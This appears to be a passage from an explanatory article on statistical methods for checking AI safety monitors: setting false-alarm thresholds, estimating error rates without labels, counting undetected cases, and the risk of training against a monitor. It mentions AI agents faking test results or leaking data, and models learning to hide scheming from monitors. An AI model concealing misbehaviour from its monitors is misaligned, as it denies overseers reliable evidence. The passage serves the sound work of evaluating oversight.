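Allowing more attempts per case also raises the threshold, which can hurt detection. In a later check, Gao recalculated the 5% thresholds for one attempt per case and for ten. The text monitor caught 5 of 14 bad cases with one attempt but only 2 of 38 with ten. The numbers are small, but a company that lets its agents retry a task shouldn't rely on a threshold it set for single attempts.

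### Why 59 harmless cases are the minimum

Suppose a team tests its monitor on m harmless tasks and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The monitor then raises an alarm only when a future task scores higher. The team wants to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

The threshold is too low only if all m tasks happened to avoid the top 5% of harmless scores. Each task avoids it with probability 0.95, so all of them do with probability 0.95ᵐ. For 58 tasks this is 5.1%, and for 59 it is 4.8%. The team therefore needs at least 59 independent tasks:

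m ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − false-alarm limit)

| Limit on false alarms | Harmless tasks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

Ten attempts at the same task count as one. The guarantee also applies only if future tasks come from the same population, which apparently wasn't true in Gao's third experiment.

A threshold set with the minimum number of harmless cases is valid but often stricter than necessary. Gao had only 69 harmless cases for high-stakes requests, so the 5% threshold had to be the highest score. On average, one new harmless case in 70 exceeds the highest of 69 scores, so the expected false-alarm rate was only 1.4%. With 372 cases for refusals, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score, for an expected rate of about 3.2%.

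A fourth experiment, which predicted failures by web-browsing agents, had only 23 independent harmless cases. That was too few for any threshold to meet either limit with 95% confidence, so Gao's system raised no alarms. Such a monitor would show zero false alarms on a dashboard, even though it catches no failures.

The same arithmetic applies to detection. If a red team plants 59 independent bad cases and the monitor catches them all, the team can be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least 95% of cases of that kind. The test doesn't measure how well the monitor detects kinds of misbehaviour the team didn't think of.

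### Estimating error rates without knowing the answers

Real misbehaviour rarely comes with labels. But if two monitors examine the same tasks, the pattern of their agreement contains some information about their errors. The counts below are invented, with unrealistically many bad cases to keep the numbers readable:

| | 1,000 routine tasks | 1,000 high-risk tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag | 57 | 245 |
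| Only monitor 1 flags | 113 | 205 |
| Only monitor 2 flags | 93 | 105 |
| Neither flags | 737 | 445 |

Suppose the team has only the routine tasks. There are five unknowns: the share of bad tasks p, the detection rates D₁ and D₂, and the false-alarm rates F₁ and F₂. If the monitors' errors are independent within each state, the share of tasks that both flag is:

pD₁D₂ + (1 − p)F₁F₂

The other three counts give similar equations, but the four counts must add up to 1,000, so only three of the equations are independent. Very different explanations can therefore fit the data. Perhaps 10% of tasks are bad, the monitors catch 80% and 60% of them, and each has a 10% false-alarm rate. Or perhaps 45% are bad, the monitors catch only 38% and 34%, and there are no false alarms. Both match the first column, apart from rounding.

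Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* that a second population can provide enough equations to estimate the error rates. If these rates are the same in both populations, the high-risk tasks add three equations but only one unknown, the share of those tasks that are bad, for a total of six equations and six unknowns.

In the example, the second column rules out the explanation in which neither monitor raises false alarms. If every flag were correct, the share of monitor 2's flags that monitor 1 also raised would equal monitor 1's detection rate. That share is 38% (57 of 150) in routine tasks and 70% (245 of 350) in high-risk tasks, so no single detection rate matches both. The first explanation fits both columns if half of the high-risk tasks are bad.

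The data also fit a mirror image of this solution, in which "bad" and "harmless" swap places, so the team has to assume that the monitors flag bad tasks more often than harmless ones. The two populations must also differ in their share of bad tasks, because otherwise the second gives the same information as the first.

A third independent monitor can take the place of the second population. Three monitors produce eight patterns of flags, which give seven equations. As *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* points out, there are also seven unknowns, two error rates for each monitor and the share of bad cases. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives the general condition for R tests in S populations:

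S ≥ R ÷ (2ᴿ⁻¹ − 1)

For two tests the right side is 2, and for three it is 1.

### What can go wrong with these estimates

The method depends on assumptions that we can't verify by counting equations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three: the populations have different rates of disease, each test works equally well in both populations, and the tests' errors are independent once the true state is known.

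The second assumption could easily fail for AI agents. If misbehaviour consists mostly of faked test results in routine tasks and mostly of leaks in high-risk tasks, a monitor may be good at catching one and poor at catching the other. Its detection rate would then differ between the two kinds of task, so the method would have no single rate to estimate.

Shared errors are worse because they make bad monitors appear accurate. Suppose that, unknown to the evaluator, two of the three monitors are copies of each other. The copies never disagree, so the counts fit the explanation that both are always right. The method then estimates a detection rate of 100% for each copy and attributes every disagreement to errors by the third monitor, which may be the best of the three.

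*Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* assumes that its three typhoid tests are independent because they detect different targets. A company could make the same argument for a probe, a monitor of reasoning and a network log. Having different targets makes independence more plausible but doesn't prove it, since some cases may be hard for every method, as some inputs were for the separately written programs.

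The estimates also need a lot of data. In simulations for a cattle tuberculosis test, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* found that 50,000 samples would determine a detection rate of 70% to within about 5 percentage points and a specificity of 99.9% to within about 0.4 points. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% could then appear to be 0.5%, five times the true rate.

### Estimating how many bad cases nobody flagged

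If staff investigate every flag and discard the false ones, a simpler method called *capture–recapture* can estimate the number of unseen cases. Biologists use it to count wild animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one monitor finds 40 real cases of misbehaviour and another finds 30, with 20 in common. Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50. The first monitor caught 20 of the second monitor's 30 cases, which suggests that it catches two thirds of all cases. If 40 is two thirds of the total, the total is:

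40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

So about 10 cases probably escaped both monitors. With numbers this small, the estimate has a standard error of about 5, and the true total could easily be between 50 and 70.

Discarding the false flags first is essential. In the routine tasks from the previous example, monitor 1 raised 170 flags and monitor 2 raised 150, with 57 in common. The formula gives 170 × 150 ÷ 57, or about 447 bad tasks, when there are only 100. Without the false flags, the counts are 80, 60 and 48, and the formula gives the correct 100.

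The method also assumes that catching a case with one monitor doesn't change the chance of catching it with the other. If 15 more cases lie in a blind spot that both monitors share, the true total is 75, but the counts and the estimate of 60 stay the same.

Opposite blind spots make the estimate too high instead. The two monitors from earlier each catch 90% of a different type of bad case and 5% of the other type. Out of 100 bad cases, 50 of each type, each monitor finds 47.5 on average, and they have only 4.5 of those cases in common. The formula gives an estimate of about 500 cases, so a team would think it had missed around 400 when it had missed 9 or 10. This calculation becomes less suitable as monitors become more complementary, unless the team can do it separately for each type.

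Reviewing a random sample of unflagged tasks doesn't require assuming independence. If a careful reviewer examines 299 of them and finds nothing wrong, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged tasks are bad. Among 100,000 unflagged tasks, nearly 1,000 could still be bad. The reviewer must also be able to recognise the problem, which may require evidence that none of the monitors had.

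### When a monitor becomes a training target

A laboratory that finds misbehaviour will want to train its model to stop. If it penalises the model whenever a monitor raises an alarm, training equally rewards good behaviour and misbehaviour that the monitor doesn't detect, because both avoid the penalty.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 tasks and the monitor flags 90 of them. After training, the monitor flags only 5. The model may now misbehave in about 6 tasks, or it may still misbehave in 100 and hide 95 of them. The monitor's count is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

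A second monitor that was not used in training can help. If it caught 60 of the original 100 cases and now catches 3 or 4, the model has probably improved. If it still catches about 60, the model has mostly learned to avoid the first monitor. This works less well if the monitors rely on similar evidence, because whatever hides a case from one may hide it from the other.

Storf and colleagues, citing Baker and colleagues (2025), warn that training against scheming might only teach a model to conceal it better. Laboratories have since tried to keep some signals out of training, but that doesn't guarantee that those signals stay informative. For example, GPT-6 Astra became much better at controlling its reasoning text even though OpenAI believes it put little direct pressure on that text.

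Weaker forms of the same pressure are easy to overlook. A laboratory that trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms is selecting partly for versions that the monitor can't read. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future systems could use the classifier's signals to steer the model as it generates text. That might prevent more harmful answers, but a low classifier score would then be weaker evidence that an answer was safe. The laboratory would need to check those answers with a monitor that had no influence on them.
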